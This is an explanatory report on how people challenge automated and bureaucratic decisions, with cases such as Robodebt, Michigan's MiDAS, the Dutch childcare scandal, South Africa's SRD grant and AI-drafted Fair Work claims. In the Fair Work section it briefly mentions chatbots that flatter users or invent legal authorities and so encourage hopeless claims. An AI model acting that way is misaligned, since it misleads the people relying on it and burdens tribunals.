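Karusala and colleagues call this kind of help "accompaniment", a term from the physician Paul Farmer for staying with someone through each obstacle until that person considers the task finished. The coordinators in India went door to door to find people. Near Boston, letters refusing housing listed legal services, but many applicants did not know whom to call, and most legal organisations focused on people about to lose housing rather than people refused it.

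The study cannot show how common any of this is. It probably also overstates the role of helpers, because the researchers found many of their interviewees through lawyers, case managers and the NGO. People who gave up alone had little chance of being included. In India an NGO worker translated the Tamil interviews, which would have made it awkward to criticise the NGO.

### Why small costs deter the poorest most

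Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan's *Administrative Burden* (2018) divides these obstacles into three kinds of cost. Learning costs are the effort of finding out what one is entitled to and how to get it. Compliance costs are the forms, documents, travel and fees. Psychological costs include stress, stigma and feeling at an official's mercy. Herd and Moynihan argue that these costs are heaviest for people with the fewest resources, and that governments often impose them deliberately.

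Upfront costs deter the poorest claimants from appealing, even though an extra £400 a month matters most to them. Irula families lost income when they took time off to apply, and they paid for travel and photocopies. An office worker, by contrast, can make a phone call in the lunch hour without losing pay. One South African benefits scheme accepts only online applications, which adds the price of a phone and data. A person with no savings also cannot borrow against an appeal that might succeed in three months. Illness can deter people too. Pollitz and colleagues found that 27% of people with more than ten medical visits a year had a claim denied, compared with 14% of those with fewer than three, and the heaviest users may be too sick to argue.

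Small obstacles also compound. If an appeal takes five steps and 20% of people give up at each one, about 33% finish. If 40% give up at each step, only about 8% finish, so doubling the dropout rate cuts completed appeals by roughly three quarters.

### What representation changes

Help from a representative should make appealing easier, but it can also lead to fewer appeals. Hoynes, Maestas and Strand (2022), in *Legal Representation in Disability Claims*, studied applications for Social Security Disability Insurance, which pays Americans whose disabilities prevent them from working. Applicants who had a representative at the initial stage were more likely to win at that stage and less likely to appeal as a result of having one. Representation had no detectable effect on whether they eventually won, but it shortened cases by nearly a year in total. The drop in appeals was a good sign here,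 because people who would have won only on appeal got their money sooner and people with weak cases were less likely to appeal.

If many entitled people gave up because they lacked help, early representation should also have raised the share who eventually won. Perhaps few gave up for that reason in this programme, where, as Hoynes and colleagues note, representatives have long been ubiquitous at appeal hearings. The result is weaker evidence about people who cannot find a representative at any stage.

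How representatives are paid may explain who finds one. In Social Security disability cases, they receive 25% of the claimant's past-due benefits, up to $6,000, according to NBER's study summary, *Legal Representation in Social Security Disability Insurance Claims*. This makes a long-delayed claim worth taking on. The same arrangement would pay a representative nothing for overturning a refused place on a housing list, and $27 for overturning a $108 medical bill.

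Public programmes can help people appeal, if people find them. The Affordable Care Act created Consumer Assistance Programs to help patients with insurance disputes, but only 3% of people with insurance problems had contacted one, although 79% of insured adults said they would be at least somewhat likely to use one. Pollitz and colleagues report that referrals rose after Connecticut required insurers to put a plain notice about its programme on the front page of every denial. The programme recovered $4.3 million for patients in 2021, according to the Commonwealth Fund, though some of them might have won without it.

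### Correct decisions and small sums

Correct decisions may explain why many people do not appeal. Kaye Pestaina of KFF, who helped write the study of appeal rights, said in Marketplace's *Believe it or not, most Americans like their health insurance* (2024) that "not every claim denial is inappropriate". The inspector general's audit judged most denials correct. KFF reports that excluded services accounted for 13% of the reasons marketplace plans gave for denying in-network claims, and many of those denials were presumably correct.

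Small sums are a weaker explanation for why people do not appeal the denials they remember. In the Commonwealth Fund survey, more than half of those with a denied claim said the original bill was $1,000 or more, though people probably forget the small ones. People who agreed with a decision would also be unlikely to say they did not appeal because they were unsure of their right to do so or whom to contact. "It would make no difference" could mean either that the insurer was right or that it would not listen.

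Auditors could largely settle why most people do not appeal by auditing a random sample of unappealed decisions and asking the people affected why they let them stand. Appeal rates broken down by the amount at stake would also help. If people mostly let decisions stand because the sums are small, appeals should become much more common as the amount rises.

A randomised trial would test whether obstacles keep people with good cases from appealing. Suppose an agency sends its usual notice to 1,000 people whose claims it has denied, and 50 appeal and 30 win. It sends a clear notice with an offer of help to another 1,000, and 120 appeal and 65 win. The new notice has produced 70 extra appeals and 35 extra wins, so half of the extra appeals succeeded. If only two had succeeded, most of the people the new notice brought in would have been right not to appeal. Referrals rose in Connecticut, but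 it is impossible to tell which of these outcomes occurred there without a record of how the extra cases ended.

### Appeals written with AI

Chatbots can now explain a refusal, suggest grounds for challenging it and draft the letter. KFF notes that such tools may help patients and doctors appeal insurance denials, but does not measure the effect. The best figures on filing come from Australia's Fair Work Commission, a tribunal for disputes between workers and employers. Most of its cases are about human decisions, such as dismissals, but they show what can happen when filing takes almost no effort.

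In January 2026 the Commission received 1,308 unfair dismissal claims, 38% above the January average of the previous three years, according to an email released by DEWR, the Australian employment department. Its total workload rose by more than 70% in three years. Dismissal claims used to follow the labour market, but they stopped doing so at about the time chatbots became popular. Justice Adam Hatcher, the Commission's president, inferred that AI was the main cause (Hatcher 2026, *Exposure draft of the Commission's Guidance Note*). The timing fits, but there is no comparison group to rule out other causes.

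In research for the Fair Work Commission, about 40% of surveyed applicants had used generative AI, according to *Fair Work Commission responds to surge in AI-generated claims* (2026), by the law firm Hall & Wilcox. Tribunal members believed they saw it in 50% to 75% of cases. Wolters Kluwer's *Beware of using AI when preparing FWC cases* (2026) reports that the researchers concluded AI had lowered the "administrative, cognitive and emotional barriers" that used to stop some people from filing. These barriers are close to the burdens that Herd and Moynihan describe. Lowering them helps people with good claims and people with hopeless ones, and chatbots that flatter their users or invent legal authorities encourage the hopeless claims.

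We do not know whether AI makes people more likely to win. McNamara (2026), in *What does the FWC's new AI guidance mean?*, mentions a man without a lawyer who used AI to build a successful case, but one case is too little evidence to generalize from. A chatbot also cannot help someone whose notice went to the wrong address, or recover a payment statement that the department has overwritten.

Reviewers bear much of the burden. iTnews' *Fair Work Commission bogged down by AI filings* reports Hatcher's statement that weak cases had become harder to identify and dispose of quickly, which slowed justice for people with good ones. Suppose a tribunal can decide 100 cases a week and receives 80. If filings rise by 70%, it receives 136, and after ten weeks it has a backlog of 360 cases. A person whose income depends on a new case would then wait more than three and a half weeks for the tribunal to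 reach it.

Since 20 October 2026 the Commission has required people to disclose their use of generative AI, explain how they used it, and check every fact and legal reference themselves. If they do not, it can give their documents less weight, order them to pay costs or dismiss the case. This discourages careless claims without excluding people who need help writing. Some online platforms use a cruder remedy and suspend people who file too many unfounded complaints. This saves reviewers' time but may also deter people whose cases the platform keeps deciding wrongly.

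## Benefits: when the claimant must prove the system wrong

People who do not appeal a refusal go without something they asked for. In some benefit systems, people who do not answer a letter end up with a debt or a finding of fraud, because the agency treats a mismatch between two sets of records as proof unless they can show otherwise.

An agency that claims money from someone would normally have to establish the debt first. An official who notices that a claimant's declared earnings differ from the tax records can check the file, phone the claimant and, if the law allows it, order the employer to supply pay records. Automation can remove these steps without changing the law on who must prove what. Software finds the mismatch and sends a letter. If no satisfactory answer arrives, it records the mismatch as a debt and the agency starts to collect. The claimant then has to find the pay records,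 often years after the job ended, and persuade somebody to look at them.

### Australia's Robodebt scheme

From July 2015 to November 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services used an automated process, which became known as Robodebt, to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid. The process used data matching and simple arithmetic, not machine learning. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence, reported on the scheme in 2023. The report's overview appears in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023).

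The department compared what employers had reported to the tax office with what people had declared while on benefit, and identified 866,857 possible overpayments in the three financial years from 2010–11. Staff had previously chosen the cases that looked most likely to involve a large overpayment and examined about 20,000 a year, a rate at which the new list would have taken about 43 years.

Under Robodebt, the department told each person to go online and explain the difference. If the person did not reply, could not explain it, or agreed that the employer's total was right, the system spread that total evenly across the fortnights in the period the employer had given, often the whole tax year, and recalculated the benefit. The department then demanded that the person repay any apparent excess, plus a 10% penalty. But the law based each payment on what the person actually earned in that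 fortnight.

Suppose someone earned A$1,200 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the 2015–16 tax year, lost the job, and then spent 13 fortnights on Newstart, the unemployment benefit, correctly declaring no income. The employer reports A$15,600 for the year. Spread over 26 fortnights, that becomes A$600 a fortnight, including the fortnights when the person earned nothing. *Newstart allowance*, the documentation for a benefit calculator, gives the income test for that year. A person could earn A$102 a fortnight before losing any benefit, then lost 50 cents of each dollar up to A$252 and 60 cents of each dollar above that. The supposed overpayment in each fortnight would be

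0.50 × (252 − 102) + 0.60 × (600 − 252) = A$283.80

Over 13 fortnights this creates a debt of A$3,689.40, and the penalty raises it to A$4,058.34. The person owes nothing.

Few people had the steady income that this method assumed. Peter Whiteford's analysis of departmental data for the Royal Commission, summarised on Austaxpolicy, found that among benefit recipients with earnings, fewer than 3% of those on youth payments and about 5% of those on Newstart had a stable income across a financial year. Deanna Amato, whose court case helped to end the scheme, worked full time for half a tax year, then stopped to study and claimed a student benefit. The department averaged her wages over the whole year.

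To disprove a debt, people needed payslips that many no longer had. The scheme reached back about five years, but the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had gone out of business. The department also wrote to people at whatever address it held, even if they had stopped claiming years earlier. Staff left the compliance division's phone number out of the letters so that people would have to reply online. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact.

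Suppose 1,000 people receive such a letter, half of them owe nothing, and 40% in both groups reply. The department will record debts against 300 people who owe nothing, knowing only that they did not reply. Its officers could clear many of them by asking employers for exact pay dates. They had the legal power to do this and had done it before Robodebt. By late January 2017, the department had used averaging to calculate debts for 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had been through the online system.

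The department collected debts without waiting to see whether people disputed them. It deducted money from current benefits, took tax refunds and hired private debt collectors, and some people first heard of their debt from a collector. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* adds that some collectors had an incentive to mention the government's enforcement powers. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the agency stop collecting while a person disputes a debt, unless legislation expressly allows it to continue.

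### Why Robodebt lasted four years

People could appeal their debts to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body, but the debt notices did not explain the calculation that people would have to challenge. Some appealed anyway, and tribunal members set aside debts because averaging could not prove them. But the department treated these unpublished rulings as corrections to individual cases.

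The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates government agencies, examined the scheme in early 2017 and concluded that it complied with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation, and that another had misled colleagues in 2015 while they were preparing the proposal for Cabinet. The Commission judged that both had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, but said there was too little admissible evidence to refer either for prosecution.

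The scheme ended after two people went to the Federal Court in 2019. In the first case, *Masterton*, government lawyers told the department that it had no legal basis for assuming a steady income. The department recalculated the debt to zero, hoping to end the case before the court could rule on averaging. In the second case, *Amato*, the government agreed to a court declaration that averaged income could not by itself establish a debt. On 19 November 2019, shortly before that settlement became final, the government announced that it would stop raising debts based on averaged income alone.

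By then it had asserted unlawful debts of at least A$1.763 billion against about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026). These totals count unlawful demands, including some made to people the department really had overpaid. When it recalculated those people's debts on other evidence, they owed at least as much as it had collected. The totals alone are therefore not enough to work out an error rate.

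### Paying for Robodebt

The government refunded what it had collected through averaging and cancelled the unpaid debts. A class action settlement then added A$112 million, which the Federal Court of Australia approved in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). After A$8.4 million in legal costs, that came to about A$260 for each of the roughly 394,000 people who qualified. At the time, the judge saw little evidence that ministers or officials had known the scheme was unlawful.

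Documents that the Royal Commission brought to light changed the legal position by supporting a claim that some officials had known or had been recklessly indifferent. In September 2025 the government signed a second settlement, which provides up to A$475 million in compensation, and Justice Beach approved it in June 2026. People who had repaid averaged debts they did not fully owe can take A$1,750 without proving loss. Most others with averaged debts can take A$1,000 if they show that the demand harmed them. Anyone eligible can ask for an individual assessment instead, which allows up to A$50,000 for a psychiatric illness. The settlement also covers people who became ill after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt contributed to that death.

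About 125,000 people registered for the settlement, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). That is 29% of the people with unlawful debts. The government had told people about the settlement by post, email, text message or a notice in their online government inbox, so even to get compensation they had to see a message and reply in time. Services Australia expects individually assessed payments to start in mid-2028, some 13 years after the scheme began, according to its *New robodebt class action settlement*.

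### Michigan's MiDAS

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a rule-based system, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), to detect fraud. When a claimant's records disagreed with an employer's, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account the claimant no longer had reason to check. If the claimant did not answer within ten days, MiDAS recorded fraud, so people could be found to have lied on purpose because they had not answered a message.

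The state later acknowledged that nobody had checked the computer's conclusions and that claimants had automatically incurred large fines, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused* (2024). The lawsuit that led to this settlement accused the agency of seizing wages, tax refunds and other assets without due process, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud* (2022).

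Claimants had a right to appeal, but *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (Open Minds, 2017) reports that the state auditor found the agency's notices so poor that people could not do so in time. Reviewers upheld the fraud finding in only 8% of the cases that reached an appeal. The other 92% is a reversal rate, though Open Minds calls it an error rate.

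Michigan is unusual because the state later reviewed all the cases. Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017) reports that an initial review found 93% of the fraud findings wrong. The final review covered 62,784 cases involving 49,910 people and reversed 85% of the accusations, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017). Robert Charette's 2018 *IEEE Spectrum* article applies the 85% only to the 40,195 cases that MiDAS decided alone, and reports that the review reversed 44% of the other 22,589, in which staff had some part. By his figures, about 70% of all the findings were wrong. The cases involving staff had a much lower error rate, though they may also have been different kinds of cases.

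These figures allow a rough estimate of the selection effect. If reviewers decided every appeal correctly and 85% of findings were wrong, people whom MiDAS had wrongly accused were about twice as likely to appeal as people it had rightly accused. If 70% were wrong, the wrongly accused were about five times as likely to appeal. Selection inflated the reversal rate, but errors were so common that a random audit would also have shown that the system was unreliable. A reversed fraud finding doesn't always mean that the person was entitled to the money, because people can be overpaid through an honest mistake.

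The agency refunded $20.8 million after its review. Claimants who sued in 2015 reached a separate $20 million settlement with the state in 2022, and a judge gave it final approval in January 2024. It covers about 3,200 people, roughly 6% of those in the review. They will get back more than the agency took from them, according to Carr (2024), *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*. Four others sued the contractors that designed and sold the system, and settled for $180,000 (InsuranceNewsNet, *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K*).

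### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, parents who appealed childcare benefit decisions in time could still lose, because for years the courts agreed with the tax authority. The authority pays the benefit in advance and settles the amount after the year ends, and parents must pay part of the childcare bill.

From 2013 the tax authority used a machine-learning model to give each application a risk score. Staff checked the highest-scoring applications but could not see why the model had picked them. Until 2018, one indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority concluded in 2020 that this was unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the tax authority €2.75 million.

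The model influenced whom the authority investigated, but a separate rule determined how much a parent had to repay. Parents who could not prove that they had paid their full share of the costs could lose the entire year's benefit. Suppose childcare cost €10,000, the benefit covered €9,000, and the parent paid €800 of the remaining €1,000. Under a proportionate rule, the parent would be entitled to 90% of the €9,800 actually paid, or €8,820, and would repay €180. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the parent would owe €9,000.

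Payments could also stop before the authority had proved anything. In 2017 the Dutch National Ombudsman criticised its treatment of 232 families who had used the same childminding agency. The authority suspected fraud at the agency, cut off the parents' benefits, and then took far too long to deal with their objections.

Parents who objected could go to a district court and then to the Council of State, the highest court for these disputes. The Council read the legislation as requiring full repayment, so judges could not consider whether the sum was proportionate. It changed its interpretation in October 2019 and accepted two years later that it should have done so sooner. Until then, parents could win an appeal if the authority had misread their papers, but not by arguing that the repayment rule was too harsh.

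In December 2020 a parliamentary committee's report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the administrative courts, and the government resigned the following month. The state promised at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim and wrote off many of their debts. Early official estimates put the number of parents affected at about 26,000, but by 2025 the state had recognised more than 40,000. That total includes only parents who came forward, so it cannot be used to calculate an error rate like Michigan's.

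### Faulty notices to people who won

Software can also decide claims without shifting the burden of proof. Since May 2020, the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has used fixed rules to process some claims from survivors of veterans whose deaths resulted from military service. The software reads documents such as death certificates and either grants the claim or passes it to staff, so a missing record leads to human review instead of an automatic denial.

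The Department of Veterans Affairs inspector general's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) examined a sample from about 8,100 automatic grants made between September 2023 and August 2024. The evidence supported most of the grants, but at least 8,000 of the decisions or letters had a legal or procedural defect. Most decisions listed only the death certificate as evidence. The notices for at least 7,000 left out "favorable findings". These are facts the department has accepted, such as that the survivor is an eligible dependant, and they bind officials in later decisions. A survivor who does not know about them may try to prove something the department has already accepted.

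People whose claims are granted can also have errors to contest. The inspector general estimated that at least 190 of the grants involved wrong payments, worth at least $2.7 million in total. The errors included payments that survivors should not have received, wrong start dates, and failures to pay extra to widowed spouses who needed a caregiver. Someone whose payments began too late would want to know when the department received each document, but the letters did not give those dates.

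A VA analyst had reported the incomplete evidence lists in April 2020. Staff closed the report that month because they thought the existing documents were enough. Later quality checks missed the problem because the checklist for automated decisions covered whether the grant was right, not whether the letter was adequate. Nieberg reported in *A VA system paid out millions in ‘improper’ claims* (2026) that investigators had found no wrongful denials, but the investigators had reviewed only grants. The department told Nieberg that it expected to carry out the inspector general's recommendations later in 2026.

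### Universal credit after a refusal

In Britain, some universal credit claimants can read a decision but have trouble challenging it. Mears and Howes found that the Department for Work and Pensions freezes a claimant's online journal as soon as it refuses a claim or ends an award, so the claimant can see old messages but cannot send new ones. The notice lists three ways to ask for a reconsideration: by phone, by letter, or on a form that the claimant must print and post. The law does not require claimants to use any of these methods, and those with open accounts can ask in the journal.

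The department explained that closed claims no longer have a case manager, so nobody would read the messages. Claimants can get a working journal by making a new claim, but this overwrites the old journal and any evidence in it. During the pandemic, one woman living in a refuge had no printer, and the libraries were all shut. The department resolved her case almost immediately after her adviser sent a letter threatening legal action. Another adviser said helpline staff had tried to dissuade people from asking for a reconsideration.

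Claimants usually have a month to ask for a reconsideration, but the department has no legal deadline for answering, which can delay an appeal to the tribunal. Even after a successful challenge, the error can return. If the automated calculation does not fit a claimant's circumstances, a case manager can override it by hand, but some overrides last for only one monthly payment. Unless staff remember to repeat the correction, the claimant has to notice the error again.

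### The case for automatic matching

Governments have good reasons to compare records automatically. Income-based benefits will be paid incorrectly if people misreport what they earn, and no agency can check everyone by hand. Australia expected the package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer determined fraud cases* (2017) defended continued vigilance on the ground that fraud "hurts both residents and employers". Speed also matters to people waiting for money. The VA's software could approve a survivor's claim in two days, although one such approval, for $22,692, was a mistake because nobody had obtained the medical opinion needed to link the death to military service.

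It can also be reasonable to ask claimants to explain a mismatch, since they know when they worked and had a duty to report it. Australian officials defended averaging on this basis, calling it the best available evidence when a person had not taken the chance to supply better. This argument is less convincing because the department could require employers to provide pay records, while many former employees had no realistic way of getting them. Silence was also poor evidence of an overpayment, because the pilots had already shown that most people did not reply.

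The promised savings depended on keeping staff out of the process. When the online system failed, the department had to bring in many temporary workers to handle enquiries. According to the Royal Commission's overview in Tasmanian Times, earlier staff reviews had probably already found most of the money worth recovering, and some of the later debts may have cost more to collect than they brought in. The commissioner also said the evidence showed that welfare fraud was minuscule. The scheme cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to The New Daily.

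Agencies can still reasonably use a match to decide which files a person should look at, as Australia did for years before Robodebt. The VA also keeps much of the speed by automating only decisions in the claimant's favour. Its mistakes cost public money but do not leave a bereaved family to disprove a debt.

### What better software would not have fixed

Robodebt had software faults. The system sometimes deleted income people had declared, counted earnings twice when an employer's name did not match, and went down. Fixing these faults would have left averaging in place, because that calculation worked as officials intended. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation, and the 2015 proposal to Cabinet avoided the problem by not mentioning averaging.

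In Michigan, the decisive choice was to let MiDAS issue fraud findings without a human check. The agency ended this in August 2015 by requiring trained staff to review every potential fraud case. The Dutch model discriminated in choosing whom to investigate, so it is partly responsible for who suffered, but a fairer model would have subjected a different group of parents to the same all-or-nothing rule. Britain's frozen journals are a design choice that the department has defended. The VA's letters come closest to a pure software fault, since a programmer could add the missing evidence and findings, but staff decided in 2020 that the letters did not need them.

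Software increased the scale of averaging. Before Robodebt, Australian compliance officers used averaging only in limited circumstances, often after the claimant had agreed that the figure matched their real income. In September 2016 the department went from testing its online system on about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week, the number of cases its staff used to review in a year.

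## Reviews that repeat the automated check

Some Australians overturned their Robodebt debts because tribunal members asked whether averaged income proved anything. If the members had only repeated the averaging, every debt would have stood. South Africa uses an appeal much like that kind of repeat for the Social Relief of Distress (SRD) grant, one of its largest benefits, and people lodge about 10 million of these appeals a year.

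The government introduced the grant in May 2020 as pandemic relief for working-age adults and has repeatedly extended it. It pays about 8 million people R370 a month, less than half the official food poverty line of R855. People must apply online and in English, although the South African Social Security Agency (SASSA), which runs the grant, takes applications for other grants at its offices.

### One test, applied twice

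An applicant must have less than R624 a month in income or financial support. Each month SASSA's software looks for the applicant in government databases, such as those for tax, unemployment insurance and student aid, and checks with the banks how much money has entered their account. The software matches records and applies a fixed threshold, without machine learning. If the deposits come to more than R624, it refuses the grant for that month, regardless of who sent the money or why.

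Suppose a woman earns R500 from casual work and her brother sends R200 to buy their mother's medicine. Her income is below the R624 limit, but her deposits total R700, so she gets nothing. She has 90 days to appeal online. The regulations forbid her to submit anything she did not provide when she applied, and the application form has no space to explain a deposit. *Systemic exclusion from a South African social assistance transfer* (Howson, Baduza and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in practice, the appeal repeats the automated bank check, which compares the same R700 with the same limit.

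The minister appoints a tribunal to decide the appeals, and The Citizen describes its members as independent professionals from outside the department and the agency. But a reviewer who is not allowed to learn about the medicine has no reason to decide differently.

The results fit that design. SASSA began its bank checks in June 2022. From then until October, the last month for which Howson and colleagues found detailed figures, every appeal against a refusal based on bank deposits failed. The Department of Social Development says it approved about 2% of roughly 10 million appeals in the 2023/24 financial year, but George Herald (2024) also gives the number of approvals as about 112,000, which would be nearer 1%. An official presented the figures as a success of better data checks and added that "most appellants now realise that even appealing may not yield positive results".

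A low reversal rate, such as this 1% or 2%, proves little on its own. The review procedure is stronger evidence, because if reviewers cannot reverse a certain kind of mistake, every mistake of that kind goes uncorrected, however many people appeal.

Some appeals succeed. Repeating the check can produce a different result if someone has updated a record in the meantime. In the survey by Howson and colleagues, people whom SASSA had refused over a failed identity check or a supposed debt were more likely to win than people it had refused over their deposits. Only 32 people in the survey had ever won an appeal, so the comparison is rough.

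### How many refusals are wrong

According to the High Court judgment on the scheme, *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025), 14 million people applied for the grant in March 2023 and SASSA approved 8.3 million. Nobody has audited a random sample of the other 5.7 million. The error rates people cite come from the campaigners who brought the case, the Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants, and are older than they appear.

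In the High Court, the campaigners relied on an October 2021 report by the Southern African Labour and Development Research Unit. According to the report, the employment data were one to two years out of date and people change jobs often, which suggested that the scheme was rejecting 35% of eligible claimants, or 4.5 million out of 13 million. At the appeal hearing in August 2026, the campaigners' counsel, Jason Brickhill, said some sources indicated that database errors wrongly excluded as many as 33% of applicants (Roberts 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*). That figure probably comes from a 2021 estimate, cited by Howson and colleagues, that the early scheme had refused about 33% of applications, almost all of them wrongly.

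Both numbers are for a version of the grant that relied on databases alone. Since 2022, bank checks have been the main test of income, and SASSA has said it now updates the databases more often. If the 35% rate had still held in March 2023, and SASSA had approved nobody who was ineligible, about 12.8 million applicants would have been eligible and 4.5 million of the 5.7 million refusals would have been wrong. However, this calculation depends on an old estimate. Brickhill's other figure, that the tribunal refuses 99% of about a million appeals a month, is much more reliable because it nearly matches the department's own count.

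More recently, Howson and colleagues surveyed 900 poor adults who had missed the grant in at least one month between December 2023 and February 2024. Based on their self-reported circumstances, an average of 76% met the criteria each month. The sample includes only people who had missed the grant, so 76% is not a national error rate. Campaign groups also helped distribute the survey, and the researchers work for the institute that brought the case.

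Howson and colleagues' study is more useful for showing what goes wrong. SASSA gave "alternative income" as the reason for 71% of refusals in the sample, but the researchers judged that only 24% of the people refused had enough money to be ineligible. They also asked people who had failed the bank check what the money in their accounts was. Of 230 answers, 51 described money received for somebody else and only 31 described payment for work. One person's mother sewed clothes for members of her church and collected the payments through her child's account. Another person had received money from a sister to travel to a job interview.

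About 84% of those who had applied said they had appealed at least once, but only 5.9% of those who appealed had ever won. The appeal rate alone would look healthy in an annual report. One interviewee said they had never appealed because other people said it changed nothing.

### The High Court and the Treasury

Judge Leonard Twala ruled for the campaigners on 23 January 2025. Their evidence included sworn statements from 79 grant applicants, according to the Institute for Economic Justice (2025). Twala accepted that a scheme spending public money needs safeguards against fraud and waste. But he held that the safeguards had to be reasonable and that the government could not use them to cut the number of eligible people it paid.

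Twala held that "income" means regular money from work, business or investments, and "financial support" means regular money that a person has a legal right to receive. A brother's R200 is neither, so a bank check that counts every deposit does not apply the test in the regulations. Both sides accepted that the records in the government's databases were unreliable, and the judge thought it absurd to expect poor applicants to keep them up to date. Twala also found no good reason to deny them the face-to-face applications available for other grants, and declared the ban on new evidence in appeals unconstitutional. But Twala rejected the campaigners' challenge to two questions on the application form about how people support themselves.

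The judge also found an ulterior purpose. The government accepted that as many as 18.3 million people might qualify but had budgeted for at most 10.5 million, and Twala concluded that it kept flawed checks to hold down the cost. The Treasury denied this, arguing that bank records were the most reliable proof of income available for a scheme of this size and that without them the state would pay people who did not need the money. Leaving gifts and loans out of the calculation could increase the cost by up to R60 billion a year.

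The Treasury argued that appeals could correct wrongful refusals, and that the government could widen them to admit further information. The government's lawyers conceded that the existing process was too narrow and that a proper one would rehear the whole case. The Treasury was therefore defending the error rate of the first check by relying on a remedy that did not yet exist. Twala doubted that a wider appeal would be enough, because people would still wait too long for money they needed for food. SASSA also repeats the check every month, so an applicant who regularly lets her mother use her account might have to win twelve appeals a year unless the agency recorded her explanation and applied it to later months.

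The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. Herman van Eeden, counsel for the department, said that adding human intervention to a system of about 15 million people would cause "administrative paralysis", according to Damons (2026), in *South Africa*. Van Eeden acknowledged that outdated databases could wrongly exclude people, but said they could have their information corrected and appeal. This is a fair answer for someone whom the unemployment fund still lists by mistake. It does not help the woman with the medicine money, because her bank record is accurate and the mistake was to treat the money as her income.

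Gilbert Marcus, counsel for the Treasury, told the judges that the campaigners' demands would cost at least R93 billion a year. Damons reports an upper figure of R139 billion, and Roberts reports R109 billion. Those sums cover a larger grant and a higher income limit, so they are of little use for estimating the cost of a better appeal. The judges pressed the government on its online-only rule, and one asked why SASSA's offices could not help people who cannot afford a phone. Marcus pointed to self-help kiosks at the offices, but Brickhill said these were only a pilot at some of them.

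The court reserved judgment and had still not ruled on 25 November 2026, when officials told Parliament that the delay was holding up their plan for a permanent income grant (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*).

### When a person reviews what the software selected

Putting a person in charge of the review does not solve the problem if software decides what that person looks at. A ProPublica investigation by Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023), *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, described a program that the American insurer Cigna used for some bills. The program compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of the tests and treatments that the company accepted for it, and sent mismatches to doctors, who could reject them in batches. Over two months in 2022, doctors signed more than 300,000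 refusals, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, which is too little time to read a medical file. Cigna disputed the account and described the program as a way to pay routine claims faster.

Other tools leave the reviewer enough time but narrow the evidence they see. Since 2021 the US Department of Veterans Affairs has used software to gather evidence for some disability claims, starting with high blood pressure. The software searches a veteran's medical records and puts the relevant entries into a summary for the employee who decides the claim. This spares the employee a long search, but if the summary omits an important reading, an employee who relies on it may make the wrong decision even after judging the summary correctly.

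Accuracy figures for tools of this kind may not count what a summary leaves out. Suppose a file contains 20 relevant entries and the summary copies 15 of them correctly. An auditor who checks only the summary will score it at 100%, and would have to search the file to find that a quarter of the evidence is missing. A veteran could lose an appeal because of the same gap if the second reviewer starts from the first one's summary. In Tennessee, the employee who moved towards ending Patrick Guyton's health cover made this kind of mistake with a much simpler system, by trusting the usual screen.

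### How far people defer to automated advice

Reviewers can follow a wrong automated suggestion even when they have all the evidence in front of them, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

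Reviewers also have trouble noticing that a system is unfair. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment in which 1,400 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending choices with AI advice. The professionals were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one programmed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In interviews, some participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

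The work it takes to disagree also affects how people review decisions. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues asked 2,784 people to check AI suggestions in an annotation task. When participants had to supply a correction for each error they flagged, they engaged less and accepted more wrong suggestions. Many offices similarly let a reviewer uphold a decision with one click but require a written justification to change it.

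People may not trust machines more than they trust other people. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants. Participants followed advice from an algorithm no more than the same advice from a human expert. The civil servants took part shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, which may have made them warier than usual. If the finding holds more widely, part of the problem is that reviewers defer to any earlier opinion, and a reviewer who starts from a colleague's conclusion may be misled nearly as easily as one who starts from an algorithm's.

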